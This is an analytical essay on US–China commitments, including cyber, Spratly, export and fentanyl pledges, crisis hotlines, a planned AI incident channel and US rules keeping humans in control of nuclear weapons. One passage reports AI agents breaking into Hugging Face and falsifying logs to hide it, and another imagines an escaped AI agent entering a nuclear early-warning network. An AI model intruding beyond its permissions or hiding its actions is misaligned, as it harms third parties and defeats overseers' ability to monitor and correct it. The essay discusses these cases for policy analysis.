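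The US government was more cautious than the press about whether China was complying with the 2015 commitment. In June 2016 a senior official told Reuters that Washington was not yet ready to declare full compliance. In October 2017, under Trump, the two governments agreed to keep implementing the commitment.

In 2018 American officials concluded that China was breaking its 2015 promise not to support hacking that steals trade secrets for commercial gain. In March, the US Trade Representative's investigation of Chinese technology policy found that China was still supporting theft from American companies' networks, and a November update reported signs that the hacking was increasing. In December the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, a hacking group that prosecutors linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms'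 computer networks in order to reach those firms. The Chinese government denied the charges.

According to the indictment, the campaign against network management companies ran from about 2014 into 2018, so at least one large operation seems to have continued throughout the supposed lull. The hackers were also harder to notice because they entered through a trusted contractor, which supports the explanation that concealment had improved. But officials also described an increase in hacking after 2016. Most likely, Chinese hacking for profit fell sharply but never stopped, then grew again as civilian intelligence officers and their contractors took over from soldiers.

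By the American account, Beijing secretly violated this commitment for several years before Washington openly accused it. The violation went on that long even though companies were the victims and a whole industry was paid to look for intruders, whereas a change to nuclear command software would have no victims to report it.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

At the same press conference in 2015, Xi gave an assurance about the reefs in the South China Sea that China had been turning into artificial islands. Obama promised nothing in return. *China Has No Intention of Militarizing South China Sea* (2015) quotes Xi as saying that the construction in the Spratlys did "not target or impact any country and China does not intend to pursue militarization". Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the statement the same day in *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South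 China Sea* (2015), so nobody disputes what he said.

Xi's pledge was weakly worded. He stated an intention, as American negotiators had done in 1982 over arms sales to Taiwan, and did not define "militarization". The Centre for International Law's *South China Sea News Update No. 30* (2015), a digest of press reports, noted that week that it was unclear how his words would affect China's actions on the islands. The following month a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said there was "no such thing" as China militarising them, according to Tiezzi (2015). Chinese officials described the buildings as mainly civilian and the few military ones as defensive.

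Outsiders could check China's promise against commercial satellite photographs. By August 2016, new pictures showed hangars large enough for combat aircraft, which cast doubt on the promise, The New York Times reported. By 2018, American officials believed that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on its three largest outposts. In September 2020, five years after Xi's statement, the State Department accused China of breaking its word, citing the missiles and military radars, according to VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*.

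China faced few consequences for this. In 2018 the United States withdrew its invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific, and in 2020 it restricted exports to some of the companies that had built the islands. By then China had three long runways in the middle of the sea. The gain was large and the penalty was small and late, so it is not surprising that detection failed to prevent the violation. Beijing still disputes the charge. It argues that American patrols militarised the area and that a state may defend its own territory, which would mean that no weapon China placed there could have broken the promise.

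### Promises about missile and nuclear exports

From the early 1990s China gave the United States a series of assurances about what it would not sell, and usually received something in return. In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese sales of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. In October 1994, according to the joint statement released by the State Department, Washington agreed to lift the sanctions and China agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The figures came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of states that restrict such exports.

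China kept the precise part of that promise. Diamond reports that American officials acknowledged China had stopped selling complete missiles and their main sections, but it continued to sell components and technology, notably to Pakistan and Iran. The two governments disagreed about whether those sales broke the promise. China had said it would follow the regime's guidelines, and Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, said this did not necessarily cover everything on the regime's detailed lists. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), he also called China's promise unilateral and not internationally binding.

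The nuclear assurances had a better record. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit, and in October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* recounts. It also promised in writing to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton then put into effect a civilian nuclear trade agreement that had been on hold since 1985. China could now expect to buy American reactor technology, which was probably worth more to it than the sales it was giving up.

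In November 2000 China made a broader promise about missiles, when a foreign ministry spokesman said the country would not assist others "in any way" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and would soon publish a list of controlled exports. The same day, the United States waived sanctions for past sales and resumed work on licences for American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, 2000). Republicans objected that China had broken such promises before. The Clinton administration had prepared for another breach by excluding "any transfers that might occur in the future" from the waiver (Washington File, *Excerpts of Boucher Statement*, 2000).

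On 1 September 2001, less than ten months after China's pledge, the Bush administration imposed new sanctions because a Chinese company had apparently sent missile technology to Pakistan. Just before that, a Chinese spokesman had insisted that China was following its policy to the letter, the Arms Control Association reported. China published the promised list in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge and shortly before a summit. In 2003 the United States again imposed sanctions on NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), which noted persistent questions about enforcement. Washington was still penalising Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme in 2024.

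The missile promises failed only in part. By the American account, China silently violated them, or at least let its companies do so, and it is often unclear which. But the bargaining also left China with published export rules, officials who apply them and a licensing system that did not exist in 1994. American negotiators had pressed for this in 1998 because they thought vague assurances would be easier to enforce once they were part of Chinese law. Neither government has publicly done anything similar with the Lima sentence since 2024.

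### The fentanyl commitments

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, and by 2018 it was killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. Obama and Hu had promised in 2009 to cooperate more closely on drugs and precursors, the chemicals used to make them. At a dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Xi told Trump that China would control fentanyl and all its chemical relatives as a class. Previously, Chinese laboratories could change a molecule slightly and sell the new version legally until regulators controlled it too.

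China's new fentanyl rule was public and took effect on 1 May 2019. American drug officials said that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell almost to nothing. But Chinese companies kept selling precursors to Mexican cartels, which made the drug themselves and smuggled it north. In August 2019 Trump complained that Xi had not kept a promise to stop fentanyl sales to the United States. Xi had kept his narrow promise to change the law, but Trump was judging him by how many Americans were dying.

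In August 2022, China suspended cooperation on drugs, several military talks and other contacts in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It stopped the meetings and the exchange of information on drugs but kept its 2019 rule in force. Of all these promises, the one to cooperate on drugs was the only one that a government openly set aside, and China did so over an unrelated dispute.

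Biden and Xi revived the cooperation at Woodside in November 2023. Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory, and a joint working group began to meet in January 2024. That September China began to control three more precursors. In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, citing fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. After the Busan meeting that autumn he cut it back to 10 per cent, and China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

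American overdose deaths began to fall in 2023, before the working group met, and researchers disagree about how much Chinese enforcement contributed to the decline. As with the fall in hacking, the timing made it easy for both governments to claim credit.

The suspension suggests that a crisis over Taiwan is more likely to interrupt the AI dialogue than to make China openly renounce the Lima sentence. China could stop meetings with little harm to itself and restart them later for a reward. It would gain nothing by announcing that it no longer kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons, since that would frighten its neighbours and do little damage to Washington.

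### Cost, detection, penalties and wording

| Promise | Form | Could the other side check it? | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-targeting, 1998 | Announcement by both presidents; communiqué in 2009 | No | Both repeated it until 2022; nobody knows the missile settings | None proven; possible neglect since 2022 |
| Missile and nuclear exports, 1994–2000 | Mostly Chinese assurances, in return for benefits | Partly, through intelligence | China stopped selling whole missiles; its companies went on selling parts | Silent violation of part, by the US account |
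| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Matching statements by both governments | Partly, after a delay | Intrusions fell, but some continued and later grew | Silent violation, by the US account |
| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Oral assurance by Xi | Yes, by satellite | China installed missiles and radars | Visible violation; China disputes the term |
| Fentanyl, from 2018 | Oral assurance, then Chinese law and a working group | The law, yes; shipments, partly | China changed its law, suspended cooperation in 2022 and resumed it | Open suspension, later reversed |

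The sacrifice each promise required best explains the pattern. De-targeting required almost none, and neither government has renounced it, while leaving the Spratlys unarmed would have denied China a military position it badly wanted. But the sacrifice is easy to misjudge afterwards, because people tend to assume a promise was easy to keep once a government has kept it. The export assurances are a fairer test because China made both promises to the United States. It stopped exporting complete missiles, which were conspicuous and drew sanctions, but kept selling parts, which was easier to deny.

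Being able to detect violations was not enough to make these promises hold. The Spratly promise was the easiest to check and had the worst record. No violations of the de-targeting promise are known, but that may be only because nobody could check. Detection helped when the United States was ready to act on it, as in 2014 and 2015, when it could name the hackers and was threatening sanctions.

Those threats, and the rewards for ending them, came before many of the Chinese concessions but worked less well afterwards. China's behaviour often improved around the time of a bargain, but the improvement faded as American attention moved elsewhere. Penalties also lose force when the other side expects to face them anyway. By late 2018 Trump had imposed tariffs on about half of China's exports to the United States, so Beijing had less to lose by letting its hackers work.

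Clear wording goes with better compliance. China carried out its promises about complete missiles and the legal status of fentanyl, but it could argue for years about "militarization" and missile guidelines. Clear wording may reflect an intention to comply rather than cause compliance, since a government that intends to keep a promise has less reason to make it vague. If so, a clearer Lima sentence would mainly show which government was willing to accept one.

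Like the de-targeting pledge, the Lima sentence is easy to keep for now, impossible to verify, backed by no penalty and loosely worded. It is therefore reasonable to expect the wording to last. But if automation ever became valuable enough to make compliance difficult, the threat of detection or penalties would do little to hold a government to the commitment.

These five cases do not show how often such promises fail, because they were chosen for being well known or resembling the Lima sentence, and promises usually become well known when someone is accused of breaking them. The 1998 fact sheet alone lists dozens of others, on subjects from air-traffic control to endangered species, that a true failure rate would have to include. The five cases are also not independent, since two came from a single press conference and the verdicts on most of them rest heavily on American accusations that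 China rejects.

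## Hotlines, military contacts and the AI incident channel

A government that cannot inspect the other side's command posts can still ask it questions. If American intelligence agencies heard that China had let software issue launch orders, or Chinese technicians found a foreign AI agent inside a warning network, either government could use a working channel to ask for an explanation before acting on its suspicion. Biden and Xi did not create such a channel in Lima. Their governments already had several links, but Chinese officials had often not answered them in a crisis.

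### What an answer is worth

In the earlier example, one alarm left the imaginary American analyst 64 per cent sure that China was complying, which was slightly too low to justify holding back. China's response to a question could raise or lower that figure. The probabilities here are again invented.

| China's response | Chance if it complies | Chance if it cheats | Belief that China complies |
|---|---|---|---|
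| It gives an explanation that the Americans can partly check | 60% | 20% | 84% |
| It does not answer | 40% | 80% | 47% |

A bare denial would leave the analyst's estimate at 64 per cent, because China would deny the charge even if it were cheating. Silence would not change the estimate either if China ignored most calls whether or not it was cheating. The channel therefore helps only if China's answers contain details that would be hard to supply if it were cheating.

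After an accident, the government responsible can call before the other government notices anything. Such an early warning is fairly convincing evidence that the event was an accident, since most attackers would rather stay hidden. But an attacker who expected to be discovered soon might give the same warning to delay the response.

### An alert from detection to reply

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and enters the network that carries China's early-warning data. Someone would have to notice before the two governments could discuss it. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed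 the break-in, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The company then has to tell its government. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. A California law passed the same year gives large AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. Neither the Chinese rules nor the California law was designed to warn another country.

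Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether to notify Beijing. They would want to know whether the agent really was American and how much they could reveal about it. They would also have to rule out that a US intelligence agency had sent it, and the officials running the channel might not be cleared to know whether one had.

A duty officer in Beijing has to receive the message, understand that it concerns the warning network, know whom to wake, and confirm that the message is authentic. An agent that can enter a military network might be able to send a false message from a ministry's account or imitate an official's voice, so the two governments would need a separate link and codes exchanged beforehand.

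The first reply need only confirm receipt and relay Chinese commanders' questions, such as how to shut the agent out. If the Chinese discovered the intrusion first, they would make the call, and Washington would have to find out whether an American agent was responsible. In July, OpenAI took about a week to find this out, far longer than officers who feared an attack would wait. Jiang, the Fudan scholar who proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, allows for such a delay. According to The Straits Times, a government could use the hotline to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

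### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The new link used teleprinters, and operators at both ends tested it every hour.

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent the first crisis message over the hotline on 5 June 1967, the morning that war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled being surprised to learn that the line ended in the Pentagon, not the White House. Over the next six days the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Soviet forces nearby could have mistaken aircraft leaving the US carriers for the start of an American intervention,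 so President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

War on the Rocks notes that Washington also used the hotline during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. The crisis still escalated. After Leonid Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the region, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

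Later links carried many more routine messages. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which passed messages about missiles and inspections. Under New START alone, the American and Russian centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before those exchanges stopped in 2023. Since 2013 the centres have also been able to handle cyber incidents. War on the Rocks reports that Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the US election. By then Russian hackers had stolen the Democrats' emails, and much of the material was public.

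A 1971 US–Soviet agreement is a closer precedent for handling AI incidents. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or their communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China and the United States have no known equivalent.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

A direct line between the American and Chinese presidents opened in May 1998, and Clinton and Jiang first used it to discuss nuclear tests in South Asia. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government called a mistake. Clinton tried to call Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

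On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese base without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to him. Diplomats negotiated a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing, and China released the 24 crew members after 11 days. The governments resolved the crisis through the embassy, and the presidential hotline played no known role.

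The US and Chinese defence ministries opened their own hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Ministers and senior officers have used it mostly for calls their staffs arranged in advance. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried hotlines in a crisis, the phone had rung in an empty room. However, General Mark Milley did reach his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021.

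The balloon incident of early 2023 most resembles an AI accident. A Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States for several days. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, while the United States called it a spying device. After a fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. American officials later told reporters that winds might have pushed the balloon off its intended route, and the Pentagon concluded that it had not collected intelligence while over the country. By refusing the call, China passed up a chance to give its partly believable explanation directly to the people deciding how to respond.

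The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as arguing that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". This would explain the silence, and also why calls go through more easily when staffs have arranged them. Better equipment would not help much if the officer on duty lacked authority to answer.

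### Talks that stop and start

China has also suspended whole series of meetings. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It restored these contacts only after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke by video that December, and commanders responsible for the western Pacific did so in September 2024.

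On 6 November 2023, days before the Woodside summit, Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry held the first official arms-control talks between the two governments in nearly five years. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear build-up and suggested practical steps to reduce risks. In July 2024, before a second round took place, China suspended the talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington replied that the suspension would make an arms race more likely.

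Even so, Beijing warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific that September, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Chinese leaders seem willing to send useful messages even when they refuse to meet, perhaps because a one-way notice requires no negotiation and doesn't look like a reward for Washington.

The Lima statement did not protect military contacts either. Four days later, Austin disclosed that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had declined to meet him at a conference in Laos. Beijing again cited Taiwan as the reason.

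Chinese officials argue that dialogue requires suitable political conditions. They said they refused the call in 2023 because shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere. They also worry that safety arrangements encourage American patrols near China by making them less risky. At a conference in Singapore that June, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. American officials think channels matter most in a crisis, and Austin told the same conference that responsible defence leaders should talk at any time.

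The Chinese argument is partly persuasive for patrols, since the United States chooses where to send its ships. It is much less persuasive for an escaped AI agent, which nobody chose to send and which could just as easily come from a Chinese laboratory. Suspending talks is also an easy way for Beijing to show anger over Taiwan without using force, and Chinese leaders will not readily give that up.

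Washington has not always followed its own principle either. After the 2001 collision, the Pentagon restricted military contacts. In 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, and the United States kept its sanctions on Li even though China cited them as a reason for refusing a meeting with Austin.

### The September 2026 channel and the military memorandum

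According to War on the Rocks, the American proposal for an incident channel goes back to a meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, shortly before Xi's visit in September 2026. Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activities, which in his view become safer with more transparency.

The two governments published their agreement on the channel at the end of the visit. At the same time, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

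| | AI incident channel | Military crisis memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Announced purpose | Communication about AI incidents | Crisis communication and prevention |
| Known status | The governments agreed to set it up | The armed forces agreed to conclude it |
| Who would answer | Not public | Not public |
| What would require a call | Not public | Not public |
| Deadline for a reply | Not public | Not public |
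| Does it cover AI in nuclear command? | Unclear | Unclear |

Work on the memorandum continued in Washington on 2 and 3 November, when the two armed forces held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that meeting and the talks on air and naval safety held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai, the two sides reviewed how ships and aircraft had followed existing rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. The article does not mention a signed memorandum.

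A signed memorandum would be worth having, but the two armed forces had already agreed on rules for crisis communication in 2015, and Austin's call still went unanswered in 2023. It would help most if it let a duty officer acknowledge a message without waiting for the leadership. Even if the officer could only confirm receipt, the caller would know that someone was looking into the matter.

The AI channel also has a precedent from 2015. When Obama and Xi made their promise about commercial hacking, they also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. These arrangements gave Washington a way to complain, but according to the United States, they did not stop Chinese hacking from growing again.

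The choice of ministries may matter as much as the wording of a commitment. Bessent and He run the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. The advantages are that the two men meet often and can reach their leaders, and that Beijing has stronger reasons to continue trade talks than military ones. In 2022 it cut military contacts but continued to trade.

However, neither of them runs a warning centre or a military network, and a trade dispute could now interrupt talks on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's department helped draft new restrictions on China's access to chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Officials in the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department would be better placed to discuss nuclear command because they handle both AI and nuclear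 weapons, but they do not lead the dialogue.

### The November dialogue round

No public record confirms that the next round of the dialogue took place in November. UDN reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the round as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have said publicly who attended or what they agreed, if they met.

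The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and American officials could count that conversation because the White House had promised only an "exchange" by November. UDN gave a later date, which suggests that a separate session was still planned when it published. The lack of an announcement does not prove that the session did not happen, since in May the two governments waited five days to disclose that they had agreed to open a dialogue.

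Officials' expectations for the round had little to do with nuclear command. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would probably compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second topic could have included nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that anyone raised them. Abiri similarly proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

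Trump went further after the summit, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The three-way nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen might be another place to discuss human control. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) soon repeated Beijing's objection to three-way negotiations. Beijing may distinguish a dialogue on risks from negotiations on numbers of weapons, as Sullivan did after Lima, but it has not restarted the bilateral talks it suspended in 2024.

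### What should trigger a call

American experts have begun to suggest answers to the questions the governments left open. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He suggested that both governments first require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Technical staff could handle the alerts, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

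Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold based on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This would keep the number of alerts manageable. But an agent that had entered a warning network and not yet caused harm would fall below that threshold, and by the time it did cause harm, officers might already be preparing to retaliate. Triolo's trigger would cover that agent, but it would also produce many alerts about minor intrusions.

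Melanie Sisson, who proposes red lines for cyberattacks that would protect nuclear command networks, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. A threshold that depends on the target as well as the damage seems the best of these ideas. The governments could use the channel only for incidents that cause serious harm and for any unauthorised entry into systems that serve nuclear forces, even if it looks harmless.

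That rule would also make it harder for spies to excuse a deliberate intrusion as an accident. If both governments always reported accidental intrusions into nuclear networks, the victim would assume that an unreported one was deliberate. Intelligence agencies would dislike losing that excuse, which may be one reason the governments have not published a threshold. The agencies could also misuse the channel by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident once the victim had found it.

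Staff at both ends of the planned incident line would need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discuss the line in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. They argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The US–Soviet experience supports this, since operators tested that hotline every hour and the later centres handled thousands of routine messages. Similar tests with Beijing would show in peacetime whether anyone was answering. The institute also works on CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working if ordinary links fail in a crisis. That would help if an attack cut the lines, but in 1999, 2001 and 2023 the lines worked and the difficulty was getting Chinese officials to use them.

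Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship allows. If he is right, a threshold limited to nuclear networks may be more realistic than a system covering every serious AI accident.

### What an alert gives away

A government that reports an accident reveals some of its own weaknesses to its rival. An American warning about an escaped agent might reveal how capable the agent is, which flaw it used to get in and how poorly its owner was monitoring it. China could fix the flaw, or use the same method elsewhere before American companies had repaired their own systems. Trump said in September that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. Triolo agrees that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive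 information.

The objection is weakest when the agent is already inside the other country's network. The victim can already study it there, so a warning gives away less. The sender could leave out the model's design and report only where the agent is, how to block it, and that nobody ordered the intrusion. If the two sides agreed in advance on a short form for such messages, officials would have less to argue about while the agent was still active.

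The case against reporting AI failures is strongest when they occur inside a country's own command system. Telling China that American warning software had stopped working would reveal when the United States was least able to see an attack, and no president is likely to do that. But a fault might also make American forces behave strangely, for instance by putting bombers on alert after a false warning. Washington could then tell Beijing that no attack was under way without explaining which system had failed. The 1971 agreement with Moscow went further by requiring each side to report signs of interference with its warning systems, which is sensitive information. Both superpowers accepted this during the Cold War, with the duty limited to cases that could lead to nuclear war.

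## How American politics sustains or weakens the commitments

An American president could abandon the Lima sentence without a vote, a notice period or an announcement. In every legal explanation it published for a non-binding commitment up to July 2026, the State Department relied only on the president's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A president can use the same authority to end a commitment that a predecessor made.

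### Dropping, ignoring and reinterpreting

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known informal commitment that the United States has openly repudiated. The Obama administration described the deal as a set of political commitments, and nobody signed it. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. The deal ran to more than 150 pages and had inspections and the backing of the UN Security Council, but these did not protect it from a president who had campaigned against it. The Lima sentence has none of those supports, but it also has no comparable opponents, since no prominent American politician campaigns for giving AI control over the use of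 nuclear weapons.

Ignoring a commitment is even easier, and the Trump administration may already be doing so, since none of its known summit texts include the Lima sentence.

A president can also keep a commitment's wording but change its interpretation. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was generally understood to ban tests of missile defences in space, allowed such tests if the defences used new technology such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of the 1972 ratification hearings and concluded that senators had approved the stricter meaning. Congress then funded only tests that complied with it. A senator trying to establish the original meaning of the Lima sentence would have very little evidence, because no official testified about what "control" meant before Biden affirmed the sentence. The record consists mainly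 of Sullivan's few answers to reporters.

### What the president must report to Congress

Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making agreements with other governments, sometimes without its knowledge. A 2022 amendment extended the act to non-binding commitments for the first time. Each month the secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and explain the legal authority for it. The State Department must also publish most of these texts.

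A commitment to a foreign government qualifies if it is likely to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of either committee asks about it in writing. Officials judge significance partly by whether it matters to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests the public. The Lima sentence seems to meet at least the first and last of these tests.

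But the State Department's regulation, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), makes an exception for texts "memorializing general outcomes of meetings" between senior officials. "In most instances" the department will not submit such a text to Congress if it becomes public within 30 days. The White House published the Lima readout at once, so the department probably did not have to submit the sentence. The exception is sensible, since members of Congress can read a public readout, but a formal report would have put the sentence in an official list where later officials and journalists could find it.

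The other US–China commitments would fare differently under the act, and the table applies its rules to each of them.

| Commitment | Must the State Department report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Probably not, unless a committee leader asks | The White House published it immediately |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Probably not for the published list; probably yes for a later written procedure | Detailed rules would go beyond a "general outcome" |
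| Military crisis memorandum, not known to be signed | No, if the Pentagon concludes it on its own authority | The act exempts commitments made under military or intelligence authority |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Unclear | It has no known written text |

The military exemption applies even if a committee leader asks for the text. A memorandum on how American and Chinese officers should talk in a crisis might therefore never reach the foreign affairs committees under this act, even though it could be the most useful of the four texts.

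The act also requires officials to write down any binding agreement they make orally, but the Congressional Research Service finds no such explicit requirement for nonbinding oral commitments like the Shenzhen understanding. Congress needs an official text of this commitment more than of the others, because Bessent gave three versions of it on television.

A committee leader could still ask for the text of an understanding. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The secretary of state then submitted the diplomatic notes the two governments had exchanged. If a committee leader made a similar request about Shenzhen and was told that no text existed, Congress would at least know that the understanding depended on the participants' memories.

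The State Department does report written commitments on military AI, such as a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Its reports are sometimes late or incomplete, and in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the department to improve on both counts. In August a federal judge let the publisher of Lawfare, a legal website, continue a lawsuit over late and missing publications.

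Even perfect reporting would do little to reveal that a commitment was being neglected. The reporting duties that the Congressional Research Service describes arise when the government makes a commitment or puts it into effect, but they do not require a president to tell Congress that he has stopped applying one.

### American rules on human control

Congress and the president can keep people in charge of American nuclear weapons without any promise from China. The broadest policy of this kind is the commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop. It has no expiry date and the Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn it, but a president can replace a posture review at any time.

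A stricter rule lasted less than two years. In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying White House *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) divided regulated uses into prohibited ones, high-impact ones and those affecting federal personnel (Arms Control Association, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). SecurityWeek reported that the prohibited uses included any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Nover (2024) noted in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Biden had therefore already bound his own government when he met Xi, while China had resisted making a public declaration.

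Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance". The framework was issued to fulfil a section of Biden's memorandum, so the explicit ban on automating nuclear weapons almost certainly ended when the memorandum did. Trump's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but he ordered a classified annex and a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, and either could contain a similar ban. The public text also defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a government lawyer could argue that it excludes machines.

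Commentators disagree about the memorandum as a whole. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as signs that the administration, which at first placed fairly few restrictions on AI companies, has become more cautious. Klare may be right about the general direction, but the public rules on nuclear use became weaker, because general language about reliable and controllable systems replaced an explicit prohibition.

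Trump could not cancel section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, because Congress made it law in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, which makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The listed safeguards are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A positive human action is a deliberate physical step, such as a crew member turning a key. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and Xi had just taken.

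Section 1638 is weaker than its place in a statute suggests. According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the section's official title begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force. Its main sentence states a policy using the verb "should", and the section sets no penalty for ignoring it. A president who departed from the policy would still have to explain why, since Congress had passed it and another president had signed it.

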